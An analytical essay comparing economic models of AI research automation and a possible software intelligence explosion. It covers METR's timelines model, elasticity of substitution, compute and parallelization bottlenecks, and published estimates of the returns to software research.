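METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, takes the strictest position on substitution. METR is an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. In its model the elasticity between tasks is zero, so progress waits for the slowest tasks, and those always belong to people. Kwa writes L for human labour and α for its exponent. In the letters used here, the two equations are:

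growth rate of S = (H / (1−f))^p · C^ζ · S^(−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C·S))^v)

The first is Jones's law of motion with a new term for labour. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so each remaining task gets twice the human effort when AI does half of the tasks, and ten times the effort when AI does 90%. AI labour does not appear in the equation because Kwa assumes that AI is always faster than people at the tasks it can do, so a thousand extra copies would not help. The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how much extra compute contributes directly.

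The second equation makes the automated share of research tasks an S-shaped function of effective compute, C·S, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks, and v is how quickly automation increases as effective compute grows. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

| Input to the model | Range or path |
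|---|---|
| Automated share in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Software improvement in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's part of the combined exponent (p + ζ) | 12% to 35% |
| Combined exponent | 0.8 to 1 |
| How fast ideas get harder to find, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human headcount | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then ever more slowly |

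The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035 than at the start, and software is at least a thousand times more efficient.

A rough calculation reproduces the date. At the middle value of v, going from 50% to 99% automation requires about a 500,000-fold increase in effective compute. Software and compute together were growing 13-fold a year when the simulation began, and at that rate the increase takes just over five years. The forecast is therefore mostly an extrapolation of existing trends, combined with a guess about how capability translates into automation. Kwa's sensitivity analysis supports this, since the date depends most on β and v and hardly at all on the weight of labour relative to compute.

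In this model, the exponent on human headcount is p at every stage of automation, whereas in the formula of Davidson and colleagues it shrinks to p·(1−f). Doubling the staff speeds up research by 7% to 27% over Kwa's range of values of p, and the speedup is the same whether AI performs a tenth of the tasks or 99.9% of them.

Although people are a bottleneck in the model, growth in headcount explains little of the forecast. Most of the growth in research output comes from compute. At the middle of the ranges, p is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. With these values, a year in which the workforce grows 10% adds 2% to research output, while a year in which compute doubles adds 61%. Even automation contributes modestly compared with compute. Going from 38% to 99% automation gives each remaining task about 60 times the human effort, but this raises research output only 2.4-fold.

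Substituting the second equation into the first shows how software feeds back into its own growth. The term H/(1−f) equals H · (1 + (C·S/E)^v), so better software enlarges the effective workforce by freeing people from more of their tasks. Once automation is nearly complete, a 1% improvement in software adds v% to the effective workforce. Growth would explode if p·v were greater than β. In Kwa's ranges, p·v is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so this cannot happen, and Kwa describes faster-than-exponential growth as impossible in the model unless an input itself grows that fast. With a high enough v, the same equations would produce an explosion even though people remained essential to every step. Davidson and colleagues describe this condition in words, saying that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation spreads fast enough.

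Kwa acknowledges that the model took about 15 hours to build and write up, that its inputs are educated guesses, and that it leaves out feedback through the wider economy. Kwa would like to test it on data from before 2026 but doubts that this is feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. The model also treats all research work as one kind, without distinguishing coding from the judgement needed to choose experiments, so Kwa offers it as a forecast of when automation will arrive, not of what follows.

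The model keeps f below 100% as one of three deliberately conservative assumptions, along with zero substitution and no accelerating trend in capability. Because the model assumes that some tasks will always need people, it isn't evidence for that claim. Even with this assumption, it projects research output hundreds of times higher by 2035.

The term H/(1−f) also becomes hard to believe near full automation. Kwa cuts the simulations off at 99.9999% automation, when a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would have all of them working on tasks that once took a thousandth of one person's time. It is hard to see how they could share so little work. One or two of them would do it, and their speed would matter far more than the number of their colleagues. If so, headcount would start to matter less before full automation, even if human work mattered as much as ever.

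### How tight the bottlenecks are

Davidson and colleagues assume an elasticity of 1 and METR assumes 0, the two ends of a range. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues for a value of about 0.5 in most fields. (Charles Jones, whose law of motion the other models use, is a different economist.) At that value, research output is a harmonic mean of what gets done on each task, so it stays close to the lowest of those amounts.

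In the paper's first result, machines become better at the tasks they already do. If a third of a research budget goes to machines, making all of them infinitely productive makes progress 2.25 times as fast. If AI can improve only half of those machines, because the rest are microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, progress is 1.44 times as fast.

Automating more human tasks has a much larger effect. If infinitely capable AI did a quarter of the tasks people now perform, progress could be at most 4 times as fast for the same spending. If it did 90% of them, progress could be up to 225 times as fast. AI can't make progress ten times as fast, however capable it is, until it does about half of today's human research tasks. To reach that speed while doing 60% of them, AI would have to be about 100 times as productive as present machines. At 80%, it would have to be only about 10 times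 as productive.

Benjamin Jones applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in which millions of AI copies think at 10 to 100 times human speed. If more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer, these copies would not make progress ten times as fast. The same limit would apply to the huge numbers of AI copies that Eth and Davidson expect, unless the copies could do nearly all research tasks.

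The elasticity, σ, matters because it helps determine how far automation can multiply human labour. Even if AI is infinitely good at the share f of tasks it performs, the multiplier is at most (1/(1−f))^(1/(1−σ)).

| Automated share | Elasticity 0 (METR) | Elasticity 1/3 | Elasticity 0.5 (Benjamin Jones) | Elasticity 1 (Davidson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | no limit |
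| 80% | 5 | 11 | 25 | no limit |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 100 | no limit |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | no limit |

The maximum of 225 is the 100 in this table multiplied by the 2.25 from improving existing machines. Every limit is a multiple of human headcount, so a field with twice as many people has twice the limit. The limits are also very high once AI does almost everything. A laboratory that has automated 99% of tasks, with an elasticity of 0.5, would have up to 10,000 times the labour of its staff alone, well above the 900-fold increase that Davidson and Houlden assume for full automation. Progress late in the transition can therefore be very fast even with strong bottlenecks.

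Research spending shifts towards the bottleneck. Suppose AI does 90% of research tasks. If it is only as cost-effective as people, the paper's formula gives people 10% of the budget, which matches their share of the tasks. If AI becomes 10,000 times as cost-effective, people receive 92%, because the work that only they can do is then nearly all that holds research back. With an elasticity of 1, their share would stay at 10% however cost-effective AI became. This difference is observable, because a laboratory should bid up the pay of the researchers it still needs if people are a tightening bottleneck, but not if AI substitutes for them easily.

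The evidence for an elasticity near 0.5 comes mainly from Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2019), who studied hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that inputs were complements in every field, with an elasticity of about 0.5 in the median one. But they compared the people on research teams, and the same number may not describe how people combine with machines. Jones also argues, more informally, that although a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take a person a lifetime, our understanding of the economy has not improved at anything like that rate. The example is persuasive for a machine that does one narrow task, but less so for AI that does most tasks and can reorganise research to need fewer of the remaining tasks.

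Benjamin Jones makes an exception for fields in which thinking is nearly all of the work, such as pure mathematics and software design. In those fields, a sufficiently capable AI could multiply progress enormously. AI research resembles software design in some ways, but much of it consists of waiting for experiments, as in drug development. The paper therefore does not settle whether the exception covers AI research.

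### Coders leave first, then people with judgement

A single number for the share of work that is automated doesn't distinguish between kinds of human work. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group that produced AI 2027, separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. In the model, AI replaces people in each at a different time.

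1. In the first stage, AI takes over coding, which lets a project implement experiments faster. The stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the project's whole coding staff.
2. In the second stage, AI catches up in research taste. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and, by the model's definition, makes all human researchers obsolete.
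3. In the third stage, AI improves itself without people, and progress eventually levels off near the limits of intelligence.

The model takes human labour as an outside input, as METR's model does. It divides coding tasks between people and AI systems with an elasticity of substitution of about a third, slightly higher than METR's zero. When the forecasters replaced the AI 2027 version of the model, they lowered the growth they expected in the leading project's compute and workforce. Together, these two changes moved their predicted date for a superhuman coder about a year later, but the forecasters did not report how much of that shift came from slower workforce growth.

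The model treats taste differently from coding. AI replaces the researchers whose judgement it exceeds, starting with the weakest, and the project's overall taste is the average over everyone who remains, including AI. Hiring more people of the same ability doesn't raise that average, so the number of people matters mainly for coding, and matters less as AI takes coding over. The quality of the best people matters until AI surpasses them. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate that the best researchers' taste is a little over four times the median researcher's. Averaging probably understates their influence, since one person with good judgement can set the direction for hundreds of others.

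The milestones' definitions don't require human work to have ended, although their names suggest it. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. At that point, AI alone produces as much as people alone, because each is good at tasks the other does badly. Together they produce far more. In the median run of the model in the August update by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, AI multiplies engineers' output 32-fold at this milestone, and Kokotajlo's own estimate is 20-fold. A company that dismissed its engineers on that day would therefore lose at least 95% of its coding output.

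The same reasoning applies to the later milestone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. That is a much lower bar than making people obsolete. A company could pass it and still get substantially more research done with its staff than without them. The forecast date of this milestone is therefore likely to be earlier than the date when headcount stops mattering.

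How much too early depends on how fast the last human tasks are automated, and these forecasts have been changing quickly. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was 2031. By August 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds of it arriving before 2029, and in November all the forecasters on the team expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The November change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

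Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the evidence does not fully support the forecast. Faster AI research shows that AI is automating AI research, but not that the next step, to AI that matches top experts in virtually every field, is just one more research milestone. That step may require data from outside AI research. Tadepalli also considers extra experiment compute a likely cause of the acceleration, in which case less of the acceleration reflects AI taking over human work.

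### Whether the human share ever reaches zero

METR's model and the AI Futures Model both use an S-shaped curve for automation, but they differ on the role of people because the curves level off at different values. METR's levels off at 100%, so AI never quite reaches full automation. The AI Futures curve for coding rises toward 105%, so it crosses 100%, and people are then irrelevant to coding. If the two curves are otherwise identical, METR's is at about 95% at that point. People still limit all coding in METR's model, though AI has multiplied their effort on each remaining task by 21.

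Kwa calls the 105% ceiling somewhat arbitrary. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead answer that a curve that stopped at exactly 100% would mean people always do some important coding tasks better than AI, which they consider unrealistic. Their argument is stronger for the distant future, since nobody has identified a coding task that machines could never learn. But the ceiling also determines when full automation happens, and no evidence favors 105% over 101% or 120%. With a ceiling of 101%, full automation would come when METR's curve reaches 99%, which at Kwa's middle values takes about a hundred times more effective compute than reaching 95%.

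Kwa's broader complaint is that the AI Futures Model had 33 parameters in its December version and was extremely sensitive to one of them, how fast the length of tasks AI can complete will grow. Changing that assumption could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's version has eight parameters. The August update partly addressed this criticism by relying more on estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers and less on task length.

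The AI Futures forecasters in turn criticise the model by Davidson and Houlden that leaves people out. It converts every improvement in AI into an equivalent number of parallel workers, but they consider the quality of research judgement a much more natural measure. It also needs a preset schedule for the gradual handover from people to AI, whereas the forecasters' own model calculates the handover with the same equations as everything else. Their model is less explosive once people no longer contribute. With Lifland's December 2025 parameters, if only research judgement improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the median case, although doublings got faster in 38% of simulations.

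Someone who thinks headcount is only a starting condition can accept nearly all of the mathematics in these models. They can agree that people matter until the last task is automated, but argue that this is a short time if it happens in 2028 or 2032. Those who see human researchers as a bottleneck reply that this is the period in which laboratories and governments have decisions to make, and that a laboratory with 95% of its tasks automated may be far closer to one at 50% than to one at 100%. With an elasticity of substitution of zero, automating 95% of tasks multiplies the laboratory's human effort 20-fold, while automating the remaining 5% removes the limit set by human effort.

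## The view that compute or coordination is the real limit

If AI systems remove the limit that human effort places on research, progress speeds up only until something else limits it. That could be the supply of chips for experiments or the difficulty of dividing a research problem among a very large number of workers. If either limit is already severe, another thousand researchers would add little, whether they were people or AI systems.

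### Thinking competes with experiments for chips

AI systems that do research run on the same kind of chips as the experiments they design. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concludes from this that, since experiments limit research output, a company should run no copies of an AI whose ideas are no better than those of its best human researchers.

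That follows if extra thinking adds nothing. If thinking still helps, the answer depends on how many copies the chips could run. Under the formula R = L^α · C^(1−α) with equal weights, a company benefits from running AI researchers once its chips could support more of them than it has staff. In Davidson and Houlden's example, a company with 1,000 employees and enough chips to run the equivalent of a million would devote almost half its chips to thinking.

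Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 of the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Some interviewees saw it as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, and others saw it as a possible physical barrier to explosive growth.

### What four companies' spending suggests

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the compute constraint in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Unlike the simulation by Davidson and Houlden, their model keeps a term for people after AI can replace them. Cognitive labour is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. Research effort combines this labour with experiment compute, and they estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, from data.

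If σ is below 1, software can grow explosively only if ideas become easier to find as software improves (a negative β). Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI.

To estimate σ, they assume that companies keep their costs as low as possible. A company that does so will shift towards whichever input becomes cheaper, and the size of the shift indicates how well one input replaces the other:

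ln(C / H) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

If wages double relative to the price of compute and the company responds by doubling its compute per employee, σ is 1. If it responds with a sixfold increase, σ is about 2.6.

The data consist of 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. The raw-compute version counts the total computing power available for research. The frontier-experiment version divides that total by the computing power used to train the company's models, on the theory that a useful experiment has to grow with the model it is meant to improve. The table shows their estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

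| Data used | Raw compute | Frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

Allowing for errors in the underlying data raises the standard errors in the first row to 0.66 and 0.42. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The raw-compute estimate implies that thinking can easily replace chips, while the frontier-experiment estimate implies that more thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

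In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. The price of a unit of compute fell steeply relative to wages, so in the raw-compute version companies were switching to the cheaper input, as they would if compute were a good substitute for researchers. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a single frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. In the frontier-experiment version, companies were therefore spending a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, which makes sense only if they couldn't do without it.

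Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions, though they offer one argument against raw compute. If that version were correct, adding training compute to the regression as a control should not change the estimate, but the estimate falls from 2.58 to about zero. This argument is weaker than it looks because they had no direct data on research compute. They set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The control therefore contains the same numbers as the dependent variable, and adding it could have changed the estimate even if raw compute were the right measure.

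The one-third assumption also keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant in the data, which Whitfill and Wu warn could make the frontier-experiment estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts include sales and operations staff, and they treat all labour as equal in quality. No company could hire researchers who think 30 times faster, so the results cannot show what such researchers would achieve.

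Controlled experiments would be more informative than spending records. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress.

### The maximum speed that a low elasticity implies

Davidson answers the compute objection by asking how fast research could go with unlimited labour. If labour and compute have equal weights and σ is 0.7, research input can never exceed about five times its starting level (2 to the power 0.7/0.3), even with an infinite number of perfect researchers thinking infinitely fast. Such a workforce could choose its experiments far better than people do, find mistakes before running anything and stop failing runs early. Davidson considers such a low limit implausible and infers that σ is closer to 1.

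The ceiling rises quickly as σ approaches 1. It is 10 when σ is 0.77 and roughly 300 when σ is 0.89, the value Whitfill and Wu obtained with different compute prices. An elasticity slightly below 1 therefore rules out infinite growth in the equations but allows a very large acceleration.

Davidson's argument depends on an intuition about a workforce that nobody has seen, and someone who believes that progress depends entirely on experiments will not share it. The argument also does not affect the frontier-experiment estimate, which rules out any speed-up if taken at face value.

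### When better software makes experiments cheaper

Software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips. The argument so far has left this out by assuming that a fixed supply of chips allows only a fixed number of experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A laboratory testing ideas on models of that quality could run 700 times as many tests on the same hardware.

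A small change to the law of motion shows how much this matters. Let m be the percentage by which the number of experiments per chip rises when software improves by 1%. With fixed chips, full automation and an elasticity of 1, progress accelerates if

r · (α + (1−α)·m) > 1

If m is 0, this condition is that r_cog exceeds 1. If m is 1, the weight on labour drops out and the condition is that r exceeds 1. For example, a field with r = 1.5 and equal weights has an r_cog of only 0.75, but it still accelerates if m is above one third.

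When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress in the long run. If experiments grow more slowly than AI labour, the condition for accelerating progress becomes r·m > 1, and the same field needs an m above two thirds. If m is 1, labour and experiments grow together, so neither becomes scarce and the elasticity doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. Low substitutability therefore prevents an explosion only if software improves thinking considerably more than it improves experimenting.

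This does not work in the frontier-experiment version of the model, because when software improves, the best AI model improves too, and testing what works on it still takes the same number of chips. In effect, m is 0. A company could avoid this for a time by holding the ability of its best AI model constant and using software gains only to reduce the compute it needs. The company would then have more and more AI researchers of the same ability, and could run more experiments, until it decided to build a more capable model.

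How much compute limits progress depends on whether small experiments are informative about large models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on a compute bottleneck mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at increasingly large scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and further research could improve the method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from a handful of changes whose benefits increase with the size of the training run. A laboratory that tested ideas only on small models could easily overlook them.

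### A cap on how many researchers can be useful

More chips would not necessarily solve the problem of dividing up the work. Two factories make twice as many robots as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm contribute no more than one team. Phil Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that standard growth models handle this badly. He accepts that the models include diminishing returns to parallel work, but because those returns never run out, the models allow arbitrarily fast progress with enough researchers.

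With the parameter λ at 0.6, about seven million times as much research input would cut software's doubling time from three months to ten minutes, which is a strange result. Trammell's example is a robot factory whose managers want to double its productivity. However many engineers arrive with today's tools, they will not double it in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

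Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets researchers divide work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. Useful research effort equals the available research input or the amount that current parallelization technology can absorb, whichever is smaller. Better technology can raise this cap, but the cap is always finite.

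AI research runs into the cap in two ways. Experiments have what Trammell calls serial depth, meaning that each step of a training run uses the result of the step before. More chips allow more runs at once but don't make any run finish sooner, whereas faster chips would. This matters particularly for a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens without better hardware. AI researchers who think 30 times as fast as people would still have to wait for the run to end.

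The other problem is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they can make a million plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and spread themselves sensibly across the promising directions. They can't try every possible model at once, because even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models.

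### Three ways the cap could move

Trammell distinguishes three cases after full automation, depending on how quickly the cap rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the cap never matters and the standard results hold. If it improves more slowly than research input but still faster than ideas get harder to find, an explosion happens later. If it only keeps up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

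The law of motion used here illustrates this result in a simple form, though Trammell's own model is more general. Suppose the cap doubles q times whenever software doubles, and research has just reached the cap when AI takes over. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(λq − β) for q up to 1, so progress accelerates only if q·r exceeds 1. The table applies this to the earlier example, where r = 1.2 (λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5) and the first doubling takes 12 months.

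| Doublings of the cap per doubling of software, q | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 12, 11.2, 10.4, 9.7 | Explosion at the standard speed |
| 0.9 | 12, 11.7, 11.4, 11.0 | Slower explosion |
| 0.83 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.7 | 12, 12.7, 13.4, 14.2 | Progress slows |

A modest shortfall in coordination makes a large difference. With q at 0.9, software takes about 37 years to reach infinity, instead of about 15 if the cap never binds. A shortfall of 17% would prevent the explosion altogether, because an r of 1.2 is close to the threshold. A field with r = 3 would still explode if the cap rose only half as fast as software.

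Historical data on r are little help in estimating q. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to coordinate them, so the cap would seldom have affected the data. If the data imply that r is below 1, there is no explosion with or without a cap, but if they imply that r is above 1, someone still has to measure the cap to determine whether there is one.

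Replacing human researchers with AI could greatly raise the cap, because AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs instantly, while people need years of education and then time to learn how a particular laboratory works. Trammell expects that this could bring a large one-time gain, after which the cap would still be finite. Automation also has benefits that don't depend on the number of researchers. Each AI researcher could become more capable, and AI systems presumably won't leave to found a competitor.

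### Early evidence from teams of AI agents

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the problem and the period helps to separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of ideas. Researchers could see when additional agents start to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools change when this happens. Another test, suggested in the technical paper behind the essay, is to examine past improvements to NanoGPT. Different teams could have found these improvements at the same time if each one works without the others, but the improvements probably had to come in sequence if each one depends on the last.

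Several studies from 2026 resemble the proposed experiment, although most use programming tasks. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to recreate pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. A single agent's version passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. Larger teams also worked faster. Eight agents first passed 30% of the tests at the 90-minute check, and 128 agents had done so by the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents took a third of the time, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4, although the checks were too far apart for a precise figure. The gains from adding agents had not reached a cap on this task, even with a thousand agents.

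Results on AI research itself are less encouraging. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared one agent with four working in parallel. The four did better on three tasks, including a 21% higher score on a programming-contest problem, but gained nothing on the fourth, improving the training of a small language model, which is the closest to what AI laboratories do. Letting agents communicate helped in some cases, but progress still flattened out. A test with four agents is too small to show much about millions, but it would be a serious problem if the gains from adding agents typically ran out by four.

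Better organisation helps. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles wrote low-level chip programs that ran with 2% to 28% less delay than those from agents working independently. Sharing experience without specialised roles was less effective in all seven comparisons. These ways of organising agents are parallelization technology in Trammell's sense, and the gains are useful but modest. None of these studies shows how fast such technology improves as AI gets better (the quantity q).

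Formulas fitted to this kind of data can also hide a cap. *AIRA_2* (2026) models the performance of AI research agents as a function of their number and the time they have. Its formula assumes diminishing returns to both, but it also assumes that performance approaches 100% as the number of agents grows, however little time they have. Trammell disputes this second assumption, and the formula can't be used to test it because it is built in.

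### What more people would add

If experiments are the bottleneck, extra people help little once AI supplies most of the thinking. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, if AI has raised total labour to ten times what the staff provide alone, doubling the staff raises research input by less than 1%, while doubling experiment compute raises it by 83%. Before any automation, doubling the staff would have raised research input by a third, so hiring matters more at that stage, even under a compute bottleneck.

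If parallel work had reached its limit, additional people would be worth even less. Increasing the number of workers would add nothing, and an equally capable AI would be the better choice for each useful position because people are harder to coordinate than AI copies.

Both conclusions assume that people and AI contribute the same thing. One difference is that human thinking uses no chips, which matters a lot to a laboratory whose AI researchers are expensive to run, but hardly at all to one that can run a million of them cheaply. People may also be better at deciding which experiments deserve scarce compute. Two participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* thought the hard part of research was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already generate many ideas. A laboratory would need people with excellent judgment for this, but not necessarily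 many of them.

Variety is a better argument for having many human researchers. Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A varied human staff could suggest approaches that a million copies would all miss. Trammell expects this advantage to fade, because developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

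People also still do some of the coordinating. When OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, about 10,000 of them worked at once in the group that found the proof. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), human researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another. A few people who do this well could raise the cap for thousands of AI researchers, so these people would be far more valuable than their share of the workforce suggests. But AI can do some of this work too. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), an AI adviser coordinated the other agents on programming tasks using about half a per cent or less of the text the system processed.

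## Estimates of the returns to software research, and whom they count

Nobody can yet measure r for a research workforce of AIs, because AIs have never run AI research on their own. Every published value comes from years in which people did most of the work. Davidson and Houlden therefore need a correct count of the people who produced the progress, in addition to assuming that AI labour has the same returns as human labour.

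The count matters because, when software and research input both grow steadily, r is simply the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of the input. Anyone who counts a group that grew half as fast therefore gets an r twice as high. (Economists use continuous growth rates here, so a yearly doubling counts as 0.69 and a yearly tripling as 1.10.)

### Chess tests and published authors

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, supplied most of the numbers in this debate. Their best data were 255 Elo measurements of the playing strength of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, between 2013 and 2024. A gain of 99 Elo points improves play about as much as doubling the engine's computing time, so they could express every improvement as a multiplier on computing power, as the law of motion requires. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers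 ran each day on the project's shared testing platform.

Fitting the law of motion to these two series gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that λ, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31%. The estimate of r is below 1, but not by enough to rule out a value above 1. Dividing the growth rates gives a much higher figure of 2.4, since Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests 23%. But division works only when both series grow steadily. Stockfish improved unevenly, with a leap in 2020 when its developers added a neural network to evaluate positions.

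Because this estimate counts tests rather than people, ten developers who each run 20 tests count the same as 20 developers who each run ten. A test combines somebody's idea with computing time, so r here describes the return on experiments. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues counted everyone who had published a paper listed under that field in the OpenAlex database. This method gives a student with one paper the same weight as the leader of a research group, and it leaves out engineers who publish nothing. The table shows their results and the growth in author numbers that their figures imply.

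| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Implied growth in authors per year | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 89% | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 58% | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logical puzzles) | 2 years | 9% | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

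In computer vision, the number of authors doubled about every 13 months and efficiency about every nine months, so efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of authors (r ≈ 1.4). SAT solvers improved much more slowly, but they have the highest r because their field hardly grew.

Each row relies on a single average growth rate for efficiency. That is too little data to test whether the law of motion fits these fields, and the intervals depend partly on the study's prior assumptions. According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, all four medians exceed 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The paper's interval for SAT solvers does lie entirely above 1, but the two-year doubling time behind it is a rough inference from the usual doubling time for hardware and another study's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

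In the same study, Erdil and colleagues reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy and could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Because researchers and productivity had risen almost in step (correlation 0.974), the 66 data points were about as informative as three for separating λ from β. The effect of research input was statistically significant in the Stockfish data (p = 0.004), but the input measured there was tests, not researchers.

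### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate for computer vision, which they call the best data on the question. Epoch AI gives most weight to the estimate for Stockfish. The choice matters because one estimate is above 1 and the other is below it. Davidson and Houlden then make five adjustments to reach the median value in their simulation.

| Adjustment | Effect | Result | Basis for its size |
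|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 1.4 | Authors and training efficiency in computer vision |
| More efficient training also gives more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 | Judgement, between estimates of 1.7 and 2.5 |
| Improvements made after training | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Two measurements of progress in image recognition |
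| Returns worsen as software improves | − 0.5 | 1.2 | Judgement about the distance to the limits |

The first adjustment follows from defining a doubling of software as any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. A laboratory that makes training twice as efficient can train a better model with the same chips. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that this better model is worth 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. The estimate uses 2.

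Davidson and Houlden then add improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and the methods behind OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. These can make an AI think faster as well as better. They keep the increase to 1.45 because such methods may run into steep diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same.

The progress in the data came partly from a growing supply of chips, which let researchers run more experiments of a given size each year. The simulation holds compute fixed, so Davidson and Houlden reduce r_cog to account for this. They reduce it by only a quarter, because the most valuable experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and laboratories have not been able to run more of those.

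Larger computers also let researchers find algorithms that work only at scales nobody had explored before, and some of those discoveries were probably easy. OpenAI measured progress in image recognition at a fixed level of performance, which excludes such gains, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every nine. The ratio of these doubling times gives the factor of 9/16.

The last adjustment allows for ideas running out before AI takes over the research. If software is ten orders of magnitude from its limits and r_cog falls evenly to zero over that distance, each tenfold improvement lowers r_cog by 0.17. Davidson and Houlden expect three tenfold improvements by 2030.

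The upward adjustments nearly triple the starting estimate and the downward ones more than cancel that increase, so the final figure is sensitive to every guess. Using 1.7 instead of 2 for capability gives a final figure of 1.0. Leaving out the allowance for improvements after training gives 0.8. Applying the same multipliers to the Stockfish estimate gives about 0.7, although some of them fit a chess engine poorly.

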